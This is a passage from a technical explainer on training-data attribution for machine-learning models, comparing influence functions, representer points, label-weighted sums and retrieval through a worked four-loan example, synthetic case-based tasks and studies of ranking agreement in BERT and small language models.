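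However, removing A and refitting leaves the prediction at 3, because B's loan still makes the two weights equal and C and D still set the second weight to 1. Removing B has no effect either. Removing C lowers the second weight to 1/3 and the prediction to 2.33, while removing D raises the weight to 5/3 and the prediction to 3.67.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
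| Profit (label) | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Fitted profit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Distance from the query | 1 | 2.24 | 2 | 2 |
| Label-weighted term | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Prediction after removal | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

### Why a perfect fit has no influence

The residuals explain the zeros in the last row. The readout fits A and B exactly, so the same weights remain the best ones when either loan is removed. No readout of this kind can fit both C and D, because it must give them the same score. Least squares gives them the average of their labels, 1, which is 2 away from each label. The two loans pull the second weight equally in opposite directions, so removing one shifts the weight toward fitting the other.

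For such a readout, an example's influence on the output score is its residual eᵢ multiplied by the curvature-weighted similarity φᵢᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φ, where λ is still zero. This similarity is also the example's coefficient in the label-weighted sum, so it equals the change in the prediction if the example's label rose by 1. If the lender had earned 3 on A instead of 2, the prediction would have been 4.25. Raising any of the other three labels by 1 would change the prediction by less.

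The prediction is therefore more sensitive to A's label than to any other, yet removing A would not change it. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) proves the general rule that an example's influence equals the prediction's sensitivity to its label multiplied by the example's residual. A point that the model fits exactly therefore has zero influence, however sensitive the prediction is to its label. In logistic regression, the residual never quite reaches zero, so the influence of a well-fitted example shrinks but does not disappear.

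A large residual has the opposite effect. C and D resemble the applicant less than A does, yet they have all the influence because they contradict each other. If a clerk had mistyped the profit on D, this would help the lender find the error. If profits on loans to such borrowers simply vary, the lender learns little from C and D about this applicant in particular. Hanawa and colleagues found that outliers also take many of the top places in influence rankings for real networks.

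A different weakness of retrieval is that it ignores the labels and so cannot distinguish C from D. The order of the records alone would determine whether a loan officer received C, a good loan, or D, a bad one, as the explanation.

Gradient similarity can distinguish C from D. Hanawa and colleagues show that in logistic regression, the cosine between two loss gradients equals the cosine between the residuals times the cosine between the inputs. With a single output, the residual factor can only be +1 or −1. If we use the gradient of the query's output score, C gets a cosine of +0.45 and D gets −0.45. But A and B have gradients of exactly zero in this fit, so their cosines are undefined.

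### Adding a penalty

With a penalty of λ = 1 on the same data, the weights shrink to 0.667 and 0.8, and the prediction falls to 2.133. The representer terms, which require a penalty, are now defined as well.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.533 | 0.133 | 2.2 | −1.8 | |
| Label-weighted term | 1.733 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.133 |
| Representer term | 1.6 | 0.133 | 2.2 | −1.8 | 2.133 |
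| Estimated change on removal | −0.462 | −0.062 | −0.44 | +0.36 | |
| Actual change on removal | −0.990 | −0.133 | −0.55 | +0.45 | |

A had no leave-one-out effect before and now has the largest, although nothing about the loan has changed. The penalty lowers A's fitted profit from 2 to 1.47, which leaves a residual. A therefore now keeps the weights higher than they would otherwise be, and removing A cuts the prediction by almost half.

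The influence function gets the direction of every change right but underestimates the size. For least squares, with or without a penalty, an exact formula gives the effect of a removal without refitting. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) states it for single observations and for groups. For one example, the exact change is the influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where

hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φᵢ

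is the example's leverage. Leverage measures how far the fitted value for an example follows that example's own label. It is 0.533 for A and 0.2 for C, so the estimate for A is less than half the true effect, while the estimate for C is 80% of it.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the influence function can fail to find the single most influential example even in linear models, where researchers had widely regarded it as accurate. It can fail because it leaves out leverage. With a penalty of 0.5, the influence function ranks C above A among the four loans, estimating that the prediction would fall by 0.469 without C and by 0.318 without A. Refitting reverses the order, because the prediction actually falls by 0.603 without C and by 0.842 without A. The estimates can correlate well with the true effects over a whole data set and still be wrong about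 the unusual examples at the top of the ranking.

### Exact sums that disagree

With λ = 1, the label-weighted terms and the representer terms both add up to exactly 2.133. A reader would conclude from the label-weighted terms that the prediction rests mainly on A and hardly at all on D, but from the representer terms that C raised the prediction most and D lowered it by almost as much. Because the totals are the same, checking them cannot settle which conclusion is right.

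B's zero in the label-weighted sum depends on how the lender records profits. The prediction does respond to B's label, with a coefficient of 0.467, but the label is 0, so its term is too. Suppose the lender recorded earnings before a fixed cost of 1 per loan, so that the labels became 3, 1, 4 and 0. B would then have a term of 0.467, and D, the loan that lost money, would have a term of zero. The readout would also change a little, because it has no intercept to absorb the extra 1. Similarly, defaults contribute nothing to the sum if a bank codes them as 0 and repayment as 1, but they all contribute if it codes them as −1. Yan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by explaining the difference between the scores of two actions, which does not change when the same constant is added to the returns of both.

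The representer sum also depends on an arbitrary choice, the penalty λ. If λ is 0.01, the prediction is 2.99, close to the unpenalised value, but C's term is about +200 and D's about −200, while A's is 2.24. The representer formula divides each residual by λ, and the residuals of C and D stay near 2 and −2 however small λ becomes, because the readout cannot fit both. As λ shrinks, their terms grow without limit and cancel each other, and A's term, the one a reader would care about, is tiny by comparison.

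Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, try to narrow the choice by listing properties that a good explanation should have. For example, a small change to the query should change the scores only slightly, and a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have none on any other. They prove that an explanation with the five properties they require must score each training example by multiplying a weight, which cannot depend on the query, by the example's similarity to the query.

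This rules out some explanations, but every score in the table has the required form. The label-weighted sum uses the label as the weight and a curvature-weighted similarity. The representer sum uses the residual and the plain dot product. The influence function uses the residual and the curvature-weighted similarity. The exact removal effect does too, but divides the residual by 1 − hᵢ, which does not depend on the query. A further property, which Tsai and colleagues call efficiency, requires the terms to add up to the prediction. Influence scores do not have this property. In the unpenalised example they are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero, but the prediction is 3. Influence scores add up to zero at any unpenalised minimum because the training gradients do.

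Even a fixed similarity measure does not always determine the weights. C and D have the same representation, so moving weight from one to the other leaves the readout's score the same for every query. Instead of 2.2 and −1.8, the two loans could have weights of 0.2 each, and A would then lead the list with 1.6. Tsai and colleagues prove that the weights can change without changing the scores whenever some combination of the training examples cancels out in the similarity measure. The prediction alone does not require the residual-based weights, but they choose these as a reasonable convention because they reflect how sensitive the loss is to each fitted value.

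### Duplicates and groups

The leave-one-out effect can understate an example's importance when the training data contain similar examples. With the penalty at 1, adding a second loan identical to A to the lender's records raises the prediction to 2.435. Removing one of the two copies then lowers it by only 0.301, compared with 0.990 when A had no copy. Removing both lowers it by 1.292, more than four times the effect of removing one.

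Hu and colleagues derive the general formula for c identical copies, each with leverage h. Removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always greater than c, and it has no upper limit as ch approaches 1. Adding up the single effects therefore underestimates what a set of duplicates does together. The other scores respond less sharply. Each copy of A has a label-weighted term of 1.130, down from 1.733 for the single loan, and retrieval by dot product scores both copies at 3, as before.

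Examples that are not copies can also depend on each other in this way. In the unpenalised fit, removing A or B alone has no effect. Removing both leaves only C and D, whose first feature is zero, so the data no longer determine the first weight. If the readout takes the smallest weights that fit, the prediction drops from 3 to 1. Removing C and D together leaves the prediction at 3, because their separate effects cancel.

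Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, distinguish two ways in which single scores can mislead. Influence is joint when examples that matter little alone matter a great deal together. It is masked when an example's effect appears only after others are gone. For a regression with a single coefficient, they write the exact effect of removing a set S as a fraction:

change in the coefficient = Σ xᵢrᵢ over the removed points / Σ xᵢ² over the remaining points

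Here xᵢ is the input and rᵢ is the residual. The numerator is the combined influence of the removed points on the coefficient. The denominator measures how strongly the remaining points constrain the coefficient, and it shrinks with each removal, which magnifies the effect of the other removed points. In their illustration with five data points, the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three, so a search that starts with that point and adds others one at a time cannot find that set.

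Checking every possible set is rarely practical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that trying all groups of ten among 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. Their algorithm finds the best set exactly for this one-coefficient problem by repeatedly ranking the points and updating the ranking rule. A network's readout usually has hundreds of weights or more, so the algorithm does not apply to it directly.

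In a sufficiently redundant data set, the leave-one-out effect of every example can be zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) studies an idealised case in which the data fall into groups of interchangeable examples. A model needs one example from a group to get the whole group right, and its loss rises by a fixed amount for each group it has never seen. If every group has at least two members, removing any single example leaves the loss unchanged, even though removing a whole group would make the model fail on that group. The Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over random orders of adding the data, divides the fixed amount for each group equally among its members. These scores do not show that a second member adds nothing once the first is present, so a list of the ten highest can contain ten interchangeable loans.

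*Integrated Influence* (2025) argues that deleting an example removes only the information it doesn't share with similar examples. The paper therefore proposes perturbing the training data instead of deleting examples. Whether shared information should count depends on the purpose. A lender who has to erase one customer's record needs to know the effect of that record alone. A regulator asking what kind of loan the readout relied on would be misled if every loan of that kind had a score of zero.

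### When the rankings must agree

The formulas also show that three conditions are enough for retrieval, representer points, influence functions and actual removal to produce the same ranking on a frozen linear readout.

All the examples must have the same positive residual for representer points to rank them in the same order as retrieval by dot product. The residual then multiplies every score by the same amount, which leaves the order unchanged. The label-weighted sum uses labels in place of residuals, so it gives the same order only if the labels are also equal and positive.

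The inverse of G rescales all the similarities by the same factor only when the features are uncorrelated and equally spread around zero in every direction, which makes G a multiple of the identity matrix. Yan and colleagues note that when G is n times the identity, where n is the number of training examples, the unpenalised label-weighted coefficient is the dot product φᵢᵀφ divided by n. In the four-loan example, G has 2 and 4 on its diagonal, so the readout discounts similarity in the second feature more heavily than similarity in the first.

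The representations must also have the same length, so that distance, cosine and dot product give the same ranking. Equal length and equal spread together give every example the same leverage, so influence estimates rank the examples in the same order as the actual effects of removing them.

Two loans with representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a profit of 1, meet all these conditions when the penalty is 1. For the same applicant, the prediction is 1.5. The label-weighted term, the representer term and the drop in the prediction when the loan is removed are all 1 for the first loan and 0.5 for the second. The influence estimates are half as large but in the same order, and the first loan is also the nearer neighbour.

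Researchers can create some of this agreement by their choice of score. *Under the Influence* (2026) writes influence as a dot product between gradients multiplied by H^(−1/2), which evens out the curvature. Dividing by the lengths of these adjusted gradients gives relative influence, a variant that Hanawa and colleagues also tested. With one output, the division removes the size of the residual and keeps only its sign. Relative influence then ranks the examples with positive residuals in the same order as a cosine search over their adjusted representations. In the four-loan example with λ = 1, it scores A at 0.96, B at 0.52, C at 0.36 and D at −0.36. C's large residual no longer raises its score, and B, whose removal had the smallest effect, moves up to second.

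## A synthetic task in which each case's contribution is known

The four loans have several exact explanations, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one. To get an outside standard, Yan and colleagues built a synthetic task in which a formula from case-based decision theory assigns every training case a contribution to every decision. They then checked which scores came closest to those contributions.

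### Case-based decision theory

In the theory that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), a case consists of a problem, the act someone chose and the result. The value of act a in a new problem p is the sum of its past results, weighted by similarity:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

The sum covers the remembered cases in which the person chose a. The similarity s(p, q) compares the old problem q with the new one, p, and u(r) is how good the result r was. A utility of zero marks the person's aspiration level, a result that is neither pleasing nor disappointing. An act the person has never tried also gets zero, so someone whose usual acts have all turned out badly will try a new one. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) states the theory formally, with similarity that is never negative.

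In the original theory, each case counts only towards the action that the person took, so any two actions are judged on separate sets of cases, as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out in their working paper *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1992). Yan and colleagues change this by giving every case a return for every action, including those nobody took. This allows one set of coefficients to serve all actions, but few real data sets contain such returns. A bank, for example, knows how its loans turned out, but not what would have happened if it had lent to the applicants it refused.

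### The task and the scores

Each problem in the synthetic task is a point on a plane, and there are three possible actions. For each run, Yan and colleagues placed 20 hidden cases on the plane and used them to generate returns at every other point, weighting each hidden case by its similarity to that point. Similarity is exp(−distance²/2), which is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3.

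Yan and colleagues computed the returns at 500 training inputs and 200 test inputs. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, to predict the three returns from the training inputs without access to the hidden cases. They then froze the last hidden layer and fitted the readout behind the label-weighted sum, with a penalty of 0.00001. They repeated everything with five random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run.

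The methods explain the margin, which is the difference between the scores of the best and second-best actions. A training case's reference contribution is its similarity to the query multiplied by the difference between its returns for those two actions. Yan and colleagues compared these reference contributions with each method's scores on 96 test inputs per seed.

| Score on the frozen readout | Correlation with the reference | Overlap of the top 30 | Same direction in the top 30 |
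|---|---|---|---|
| Label-weighted sum | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.828 |
| Influence function | −0.023 | 0.124 | 0.498 |
| Representer-style score | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.395 |
| Gradient similarity | −0.026 | 0.043 | 0.605 |

The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none. The overlap is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.390 means that two lists of 30 share about 17 cases, 0.124 means about seven, and 0.043 means two or three. Two random lists of 30 from 500 cases would share about two. The label-weighted sum did better than the influence and representer-style scores on every measure, and the 95% intervals for the differences were all above zero.

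### What the comparison measures

The contributions in this task are known only in a limited sense. The 20 hidden cases generated all the returns, but the reference assigns contributions to the 500 training inputs instead. A training input near the query has a large reference contribution because Yan and colleagues defined it that way. There is no reason to expect the 500 contributions to add up to the true margin, which comes from the 20 hidden cases.

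The definition favours the label-weighted sum because both the reference and the label-weighted term multiply the same return difference by a measure of relevance. The similarity in the reference is always positive, so the two have the same sign exactly when the label-weighted coefficient is positive. The 0.828 is therefore the share of leading cases with positive coefficients. A crude score consisting of the return differences alone would reach 1.

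The other scores replace the return difference with a difference in residuals, and a well-trained network leaves small residuals. In a separate run that tracked the training, the mean squared error fell from 185 after the first pass through the data to 0.13 at the end. The returns follow a smooth formula, so the remaining residuals mostly show where the network's features fit that formula slightly less well, and they are not necessarily large for the cases nearest the query. *Integrated Influence* describes the difference in terms of baselines. With squared error, an influence score in effect compares each label with the value that the model already fits to it, while the reference compares each return difference with zero. If the two measure different things, a correlation near zero is expected, so it is only weak evidence that influence functions fail at their own task.

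The rival scores are also simplified versions of the published methods. They use only the frozen readout at the end of training, so they omit influence through the earlier layers and ignore earlier checkpoints. The representer-style and gradient scores differ only in sign and scale, so their rates of agreement in direction add up to 1, and the table contains only two distinct rival scores. With 500 cases, the influence score's damping is equivalent to a penalty of 0.25 on the readout, 25,000 times the penalty in the label-weighted formula. The influence score therefore differs from the label-weighted sum in damping as well as in the residuals, although the damping affects only directions in which the representations vary very little.

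Yan and colleagues write that they do not present their decomposition as a general method of data attribution. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models trained on synthetic tables, gives a similar caution. Its generator records how it made each training task, but the paper warns that "known provenance is not itself causal ground truth" and also measures the effect of removing tasks and retraining the model.

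### Removing the leading cases

Yan and colleagues also ran a removal test on the readout alone. They deleted the ten training cases with the largest supporting terms and refitted the readout. The normalised fall in the margin was 0.0019, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to 0.0082. This was 0.0015 more than the fall after deleting ten random cases, and the interval for that difference, from −0.0048 to 0.0078, includes zero. Deleting the top ten cases by the representer-style score lowered the margin by 0.0150 more than deleting the top ten by the label-weighted sum, but that interval also includes zero, so the test does not distinguish any of these methods.

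A small effect is unsurprising here, because 490 cases remain after the deletion to determine 16 weights per action, and the readout barely changes when the deleted cases are ones it already fits well. But the ten strongest supporters of a decision in the label-weighted sum can all be deleted without making the decision less secure, so a user cannot conclude from the list that the decision depends on them.

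The methods rank differently again under another measure. Yan and colleagues took the 30 leading cases for each query and found the action that was best for most of them. This action matched the chosen action for 88.3% of queries with influence functions, 86.5% with the label-weighted sum and 72.9% with the other two scores.

### Convincing cases from an untrained network

To find out how much the explanation depends on training, Yan and colleagues fitted the same readout to four representations: the raw coordinates, 16 random features, an untrained copy of the network and the trained network. They compared the readout's scores with the true returns. They also took a vote among the 30 cases with the largest coefficients, weighted by coefficient size, and checked whether the winning action was correct.

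| Representation | Leading cases favour the right action | Correlation of scores with true returns | Decisions certified to match the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.611 | 0.393 | 3.0% |
| Random features | 0.927 | 0.869 | 40.4% |
| Untrained network | 0.885 | 0.059 | 10.9% |
| Trained network | 0.945 | 0.996 | 94.3% |

The untrained network's leading cases favoured the right action for 88.5% of queries, although its scores were almost unrelated to the true returns. Even an untrained network gives nearby points similar representations, and nearby points often have the same best action, so a vote among them can pick the right action without any learning. Predicting the size of each return is harder because the features must capture how the returns vary across the plane.

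A loan officer who saw thirty past cases that all supported the network's decision would probably find them persuasive. In this task, a network that had learned nothing could produce nearly as good a list. The exactness of the sum doesn't guard against this, because the algebra works for any representation.

The last column applies the theorem that the readout and the network must agree when the readout's margin is more than twice its largest error. The trained representation does much better on this measure, so training clearly matters to the scores. However, the correlation of 0.996 applies only to totals, and the individual terms of the same readout had a correlation of only 0.600 with the reference.

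### Leading cases that keep changing

Yan and colleagues also saved the network at several points in training and fitted a new readout each time. After 500 passes through the data, the readout reproduced the network's scores almost exactly (R² = 0.981, where 1 is a perfect match), and the readout and the network chose the same action for 93.5% of inputs. But about nine of the 30 cases with the largest coefficients at that point were not among the final 30 (an overlap of 0.539). After 1,000 passes, R² was 0.999 and about five of the top 30 were not among the final 30.

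The network's training error was still falling during this time, from 2.7 after 500 passes to 0.3 after 1,000 and 0.13 after 2,000, so some change in the cases is reasonable. But a close match between readout and network did not mean that the list had settled. Even after a single pass, when the network had learned almost nothing, about 18 of the 30 leading cases were already those in the final list. The positions of the inputs seem to determine much of the list before training has any effect.

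Errors in the recorded returns change the list in a similar way. Yan and colleagues kept the network fixed and added random noise to the training returns, with a standard deviation 20% of the returns' own. The readout still agreed with the network on 96.4% of decisions, and the new terms had a correlation of 0.953 with the old ones, but the overlap of the top 30 fell to 0.687. With twice as much noise, agreement was 94.5% and the overlap was 0.505, so about ten of the thirty cases had changed. Many cases have terms of nearly the same size, so a small error is enough to reorder them.

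### Negative coefficients in electricity bidding

Yan and colleagues ran further tests on three tasks with real inputs but artificial returns. The first is to choose how freely to approve credit, based on a census data set. The second is to choose whether to reduce, maintain or increase a customer's credit, based on credit-card records. The third is to choose a bid of 25, 45 or 70, based on the electricity demand that PJM, an American grid operator, recorded in 2017. The network receives the current demand, the demand an hour earlier and the time. To calculate the returns for this task, Yan and colleagues invented a market price that depends on demand and determines which bids succeed.

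All 250 bidding queries examined, 50 from each of five runs, had some negative coefficients, and on average 44% of a query's coefficients were negative. By the standard of case-based decision theory, none of the 250 sets can serve as relevance weights. The same problem occurred in the synthetic task with all four representations, even though the rule that generated its returns used only positive similarities.

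Least squares makes negative coefficients hard to avoid. For a given query, each coefficient is the dot product of the case's representation and a vector that is the same for every case. It is therefore positive for cases on one side of a plane through the origin and negative for cases on the other. The coefficients are all non-negative only if no training case lies on the negative side, which is unlikely when thousands of cases spread out in many directions. Another way of weighting the cases might still describe the same network with non-negative weights.

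Setting the negative coefficients to zero would restore the interpretation but could change the scores. Yan and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the resulting error, and the median limit was 54 times the winning margin. The actual error may be much smaller, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that the decision would stay the same.

One bidding decision also shows that a short list of cases can mislead. The network favored the low bid, and the readout also favored it, by a margin of 7.99. The three strongest supporting cases contributed 0.34 in total, and the three strongest opposing cases contributed −1.05. Someone who saw only these six would expect the middle bid to win. The other 13,426 training cases contributed 8.70, mostly in amounts too small to appear on a short list.

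### The same decision on different grounds

The readout and the network chose the same action for 99.2% of inputs in the bidding task, 98.3% in the census task and 95.3% in the credit-card task. Such agreement does not prove that the network also bases its choices on the cases behind the readout's score, as another of Yan and colleagues' experiments shows. They wrote an explicit case-based rule for the bidding task, which finds the 50 training cases with the most similar inputs and adds up their returns with positive weights. This rule and the network chose the same bid for 95.9% of inputs, but for the high bid, the correlation between their scores was only 0.112.

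The choice depends only on which score is highest, so a losing bid's score can vary freely below the winner's. If one model scores the low, middle and high bids at 9, 5 and 1 and another scores them at 9, 1 and 5, both choose the low bid. If one bid is best most of the time, two models that nearly always choose it will also usually agree, whatever their reasons. The low correlation shows that the network and the rule value one of the bids differently, but because it compares total scores, it can't identify which cases the network relied on.

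Equal scores would not answer that question either. Two loan officers could give the baker the same failing mark, one because they remember cafés that failed and the other because they remember self-employed borrowers who defaulted. Similarly, the label-weighted and representer terms for the four loans had the same total.

Gilboa and Schmeidler ran into this problem when they tried to infer people's judgements of similarity from their choices. If someone has tried act c and now prefers a to b, perhaps c went well and a resembles it more than b does, or perhaps c went badly and a resembles it less. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) observe in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* that reversing the sign of every similarity and every utility leaves all the choices the same. Knowing which results the person likes would rule out one reading. But Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker note that a single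 history of choices usually contains too little information to determine the similarities. They assume instead that one can ask what the person would choose if the same past cases had turned out differently. For a network, the equivalent is to change the training labels, retrain and see which decisions change.

Networks trained on the same data can also differ in this way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) finds that, under some measures of closeness, two models can have nearly the same output probabilities but dissimilar representations. The label-weighted coefficients come from the representations, so two such networks could have different leading cases for every decision they share. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of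 equally good models.

The difference can matter to the person who receives the decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares linear models with models built from decision trees and reports that the two kinds can classify a person identically but weight that person's features differently. Two banks could refuse the baker the same loan, but the baker might need to pay off debts to get it from one and show a higher income to get it from the other.

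## How far the methods' rankings of training examples overlap

Yan and colleagues could check each ranking against a reference because they had written the rule that produced the returns. Real training data have no such reference, so researchers compare the methods' rankings with one another instead. If two methods put the examples in nearly the same order, a user can run the one that needs less compute. If the orders differ, the user learns that the explanation depends on the choice of method, but finding out which order is right takes retraining or a similar experiment.

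### Ways to compare two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its position in the list and computes the ordinary correlation between the positions. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's τ has the same range and is the share of pairs of examples that the two methods put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

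Both correlations give every part of the ranking equal weight, although an explanation shows only the highest-ranked examples. Suppose two methods rank 100,000 documents and agree on which 50,000 are irrelevant, but each orders the documents within each half at random. Their Spearman correlation would be about 0.75, yet their top 100s would usually share no documents.

Overlap at depth d avoids this problem. It is the number of documents in the first d places of both lists, divided by d. If one list starts A, B, C, D and the other starts A, C, B, E, the overlap is 1 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 1 at depth 3 and 0.75 at depth 4. Two unrelated rankings of N documents have an expected overlap of d/N. Yan and colleagues divided instead by the number of distinct cases on the two lists combined, which gives lower figures for the same lists. Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap over all depths,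 with the most weight on the first few.

Researchers can also compare two methods without a query, using the vectors behind their scores. For 1,000 documents, each method's vectors give a table of a million dot products, one for every pair of documents. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) centres the two tables and takes the cosine between them. CKA is high when the same pairs of documents are similar under both methods.

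The last measure is pairwise prediction. For a given query, a program draws two documents at random and uses the difference between their scores under one method to predict which document the other method ranks higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

### Early results on BERT

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared the methods' rankings for BERT, an early language model, in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They trained one copy to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they scored 500 training examples for 100 queries and averaged the Spearman correlations between the methods' rankings.

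The influence function and gradient similarity ranked the training examples in much the same order, so the inverse Hessian made little difference. Influence computed for the last layer alone closely matched that for the top five layers and took under a hundredth of a second per query instead of about five minutes. But rankings by representation correlated only modestly with rankings by gradient, and rankings from an outside embedding model had almost no correlation with either.

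Vector length caused part of the difference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each training review as a query and checked whether that review came first in the resulting list. It always did with the cosine between representations, and it did for 95.9% of reviews with the cosine between gradients. With the influence function or the plain dot product of gradients, the figure was 0.01%, because a few badly fitted reviews with very large gradients topped the list for almost any query. With the plain dot product of representations, it was 0.73%. These low figures mean that an unnormalised list reveals little about the particular query, but they do not prove that the influence scores are wrong, since a well-fitted review can have little influence even on its own prediction.

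Normalised gradients and retrieval also ranked similar kinds of examples highly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at sentence pairs that BERT had misjudged because the two sentences shared many words. The top ten training pairs had an average word overlap of 0.56 under either cosine measure and 0.44 under the influence function, compared with 0.40 for random pairs.

They then ranked the examples again using a BERT with random parameters. For retrieval, the correlation with the trained model's ranking was below 0.06 on both tasks. Training therefore changed these rankings almost completely, whereas many of the top-ranked cases in Yan and colleagues' synthetic task were already at the top before training.

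### Word overlap and influence in six language models

BM25 takes much less computation than influence and works on trillions of words, so *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the two agree. Google's Gemini wrote 100 openings, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually", and six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, completed them. Each opening and its completion formed a query. For every query, the researchers ranked the same 100,000 web documents, cut to 300 word pieces each, by BM25 and by the absolute size of their EK-FAC influence. A document estimated to make a completion much less likely therefore ranks as high as one estimated to make it much more likely.

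The table below shows the results for OLMo2-1B, an openly documented model with a billion parameters. The last column shows the figure expected if the rankings were unrelated.

| Comparison | Share found | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Documents common to both top 100s | 11% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 within influence's top 1,000 | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 within BM25's top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
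| BM25's top 100 within influence's top 20,000 | about 80% | 20% |
| Influence's top 100 within BM25's top 20,000 | about 65% | 20% |

The overlap is a hundred times what chance would give, and Anders and colleagues describe it as significant agreement. But 89 of the 100 documents still differ between the two lists.

Documents that share many rare words with the query, and so rank high in BM25, tend to have high influence too, but highly influential documents are less likely to rank high in BM25. For the opening about the cat, seven of the 20 most influential documents were outside BM25's top 100, while only three of BM25's top 20 were outside the top 100 by influence. This asymmetry appeared in all six models, although in Gemma3-1B it disappeared beyond a ranking depth of about 5,000. Influence also avoids some of BM25's mistakes. For an opening about unlocking a door, BM25 ranked third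 a document about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, which came 9,772nd by influence.

Agreement varied widely between queries around these averages. For "Renewable energy sources include", the top three documents on the two lists were nearly the same. For "If you look closely, you will notice", the lists did not resemble each other at all. Agreement is plausibly higher when a query has a definite subject with its own vocabulary, but Anders and colleagues did not sort their prompts by subject, so they could not test this.

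When Anders and colleagues left out the Hessian and used gradients alone, the overlap with BM25's top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. The influence lists with and without the Hessian must therefore differ by at least ten documents in a hundred on average, whereas on BERT the Hessian had hardly mattered. Anders and colleagues expect estimates with the Hessian to be more accurate, and they conclude that better influence estimates agree more with BM25. But the inverse Hessian and BM25's word weights both scale down what many documents share, so the overlap may be higher simply because both keep the same all-purpose documents from filling the list for every query. In that case, the higher overlap would be little evidence of whether shared words are a good guide to what the model learned from.

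### Twelve methods in four families

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared many more methods, grouped by the information they use. Four use loss gradients, either raw, scaled to equal length, rescaled as in the Adam optimiser, or adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian. Three use the explained model's internal states, two use outside embedding models, and three use word overlap, including BM25. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five data sets covering general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and facts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents from its training data.

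Methods from the same family mostly had similar representations, as measured by CKA, and made similar pairwise choices. Their rank correlations were only moderate, except between the two embedding models, where they were high. Between families, all the measures were low, and the rank correlation between gradients and embeddings was negligible, lower than on BERT. Pairwise prediction was consistently above 0.75 only within families. The only pairs from different families above 0.65 were word overlap with outside embeddings, neither of which uses the explained model.

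The groupings of methods changed little from one base model to another. The data set sometimes made more difference, even between methods in the same family. On general instructions, scores from Adam-rescaled gradients predicted the Hessian-adjusted choices, or the reverse, with an accuracy of 0.56. This was not far above guessing, and 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other data sets.

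Rankings from plain gradients and Hessian-adjusted gradients had a negligible correlation on average, yet the pairwise choices of one were highly predictable from the other. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on individual pairs but not on the whole list, and suggest that it could explain why very different methods often do equally well in applications.

The construction of the test points to another explanation. For each query, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a logistic regression whose only input was the difference between two scores, with no constant term. Such a model can learn just two rules: the other method has the same order, or it has the reverse order. Its accuracy is therefore at most about

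(1 + |τ|) / 2

where τ is Kendall's correlation for that query. An accuracy of 0.75 requires a τ of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. If the average correlation is nevertheless near zero, the two rankings must agree for some queries and run in opposite directions for others, so that the correlations cancel. A cheap gradient score could then replace the expensive one only for a user who knew, for each query, whether to turn the list upside down. The regression learned this from 1,600 pairs that the expensive method had already ranked.

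The weak link between BM25 and gradients need not conflict with the 11% that Anders and colleagues found, because the two comparisons differ in several ways. Anders and colleagues used BM25 scores directly, whereas Schoenegger and Roth described each document by its BM25 scores against all the others and compared those lists of scores. They also used a quicker approximation of the Hessian than EK-FAC, kept the sign of the influence, and computed gradients only for the weights added by LoRA. Also, a correlation over 1,000 documents can be close to zero even when the top-ranked documents overlap more than expected by chance.

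### What the neighbours have in common

To see why methods agree or disagree, Schoenegger and Roth read the results for four of the twelve methods: raw gradients, the model's final-layer state at the last word piece, BM25 and one embedding model. For each data set and each pair of methods, they chose one document whose two sets of five nearest neighbours overlapped most and one whose sets overlapped least, which made 60 comparisons.

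BM25 often ranked examples by the wording of their prompt templates. Many prompts reuse the same instructions or begin by describing an invented persona, and this repeated wording can affect the ranking more than the task does. For one query in the general instruction data, BM25 returned examples in other languages with no visible connection to the query. For the same query, the raw gradients returned two examples about safety and one about labelling harmful text, which suited the query's purpose.

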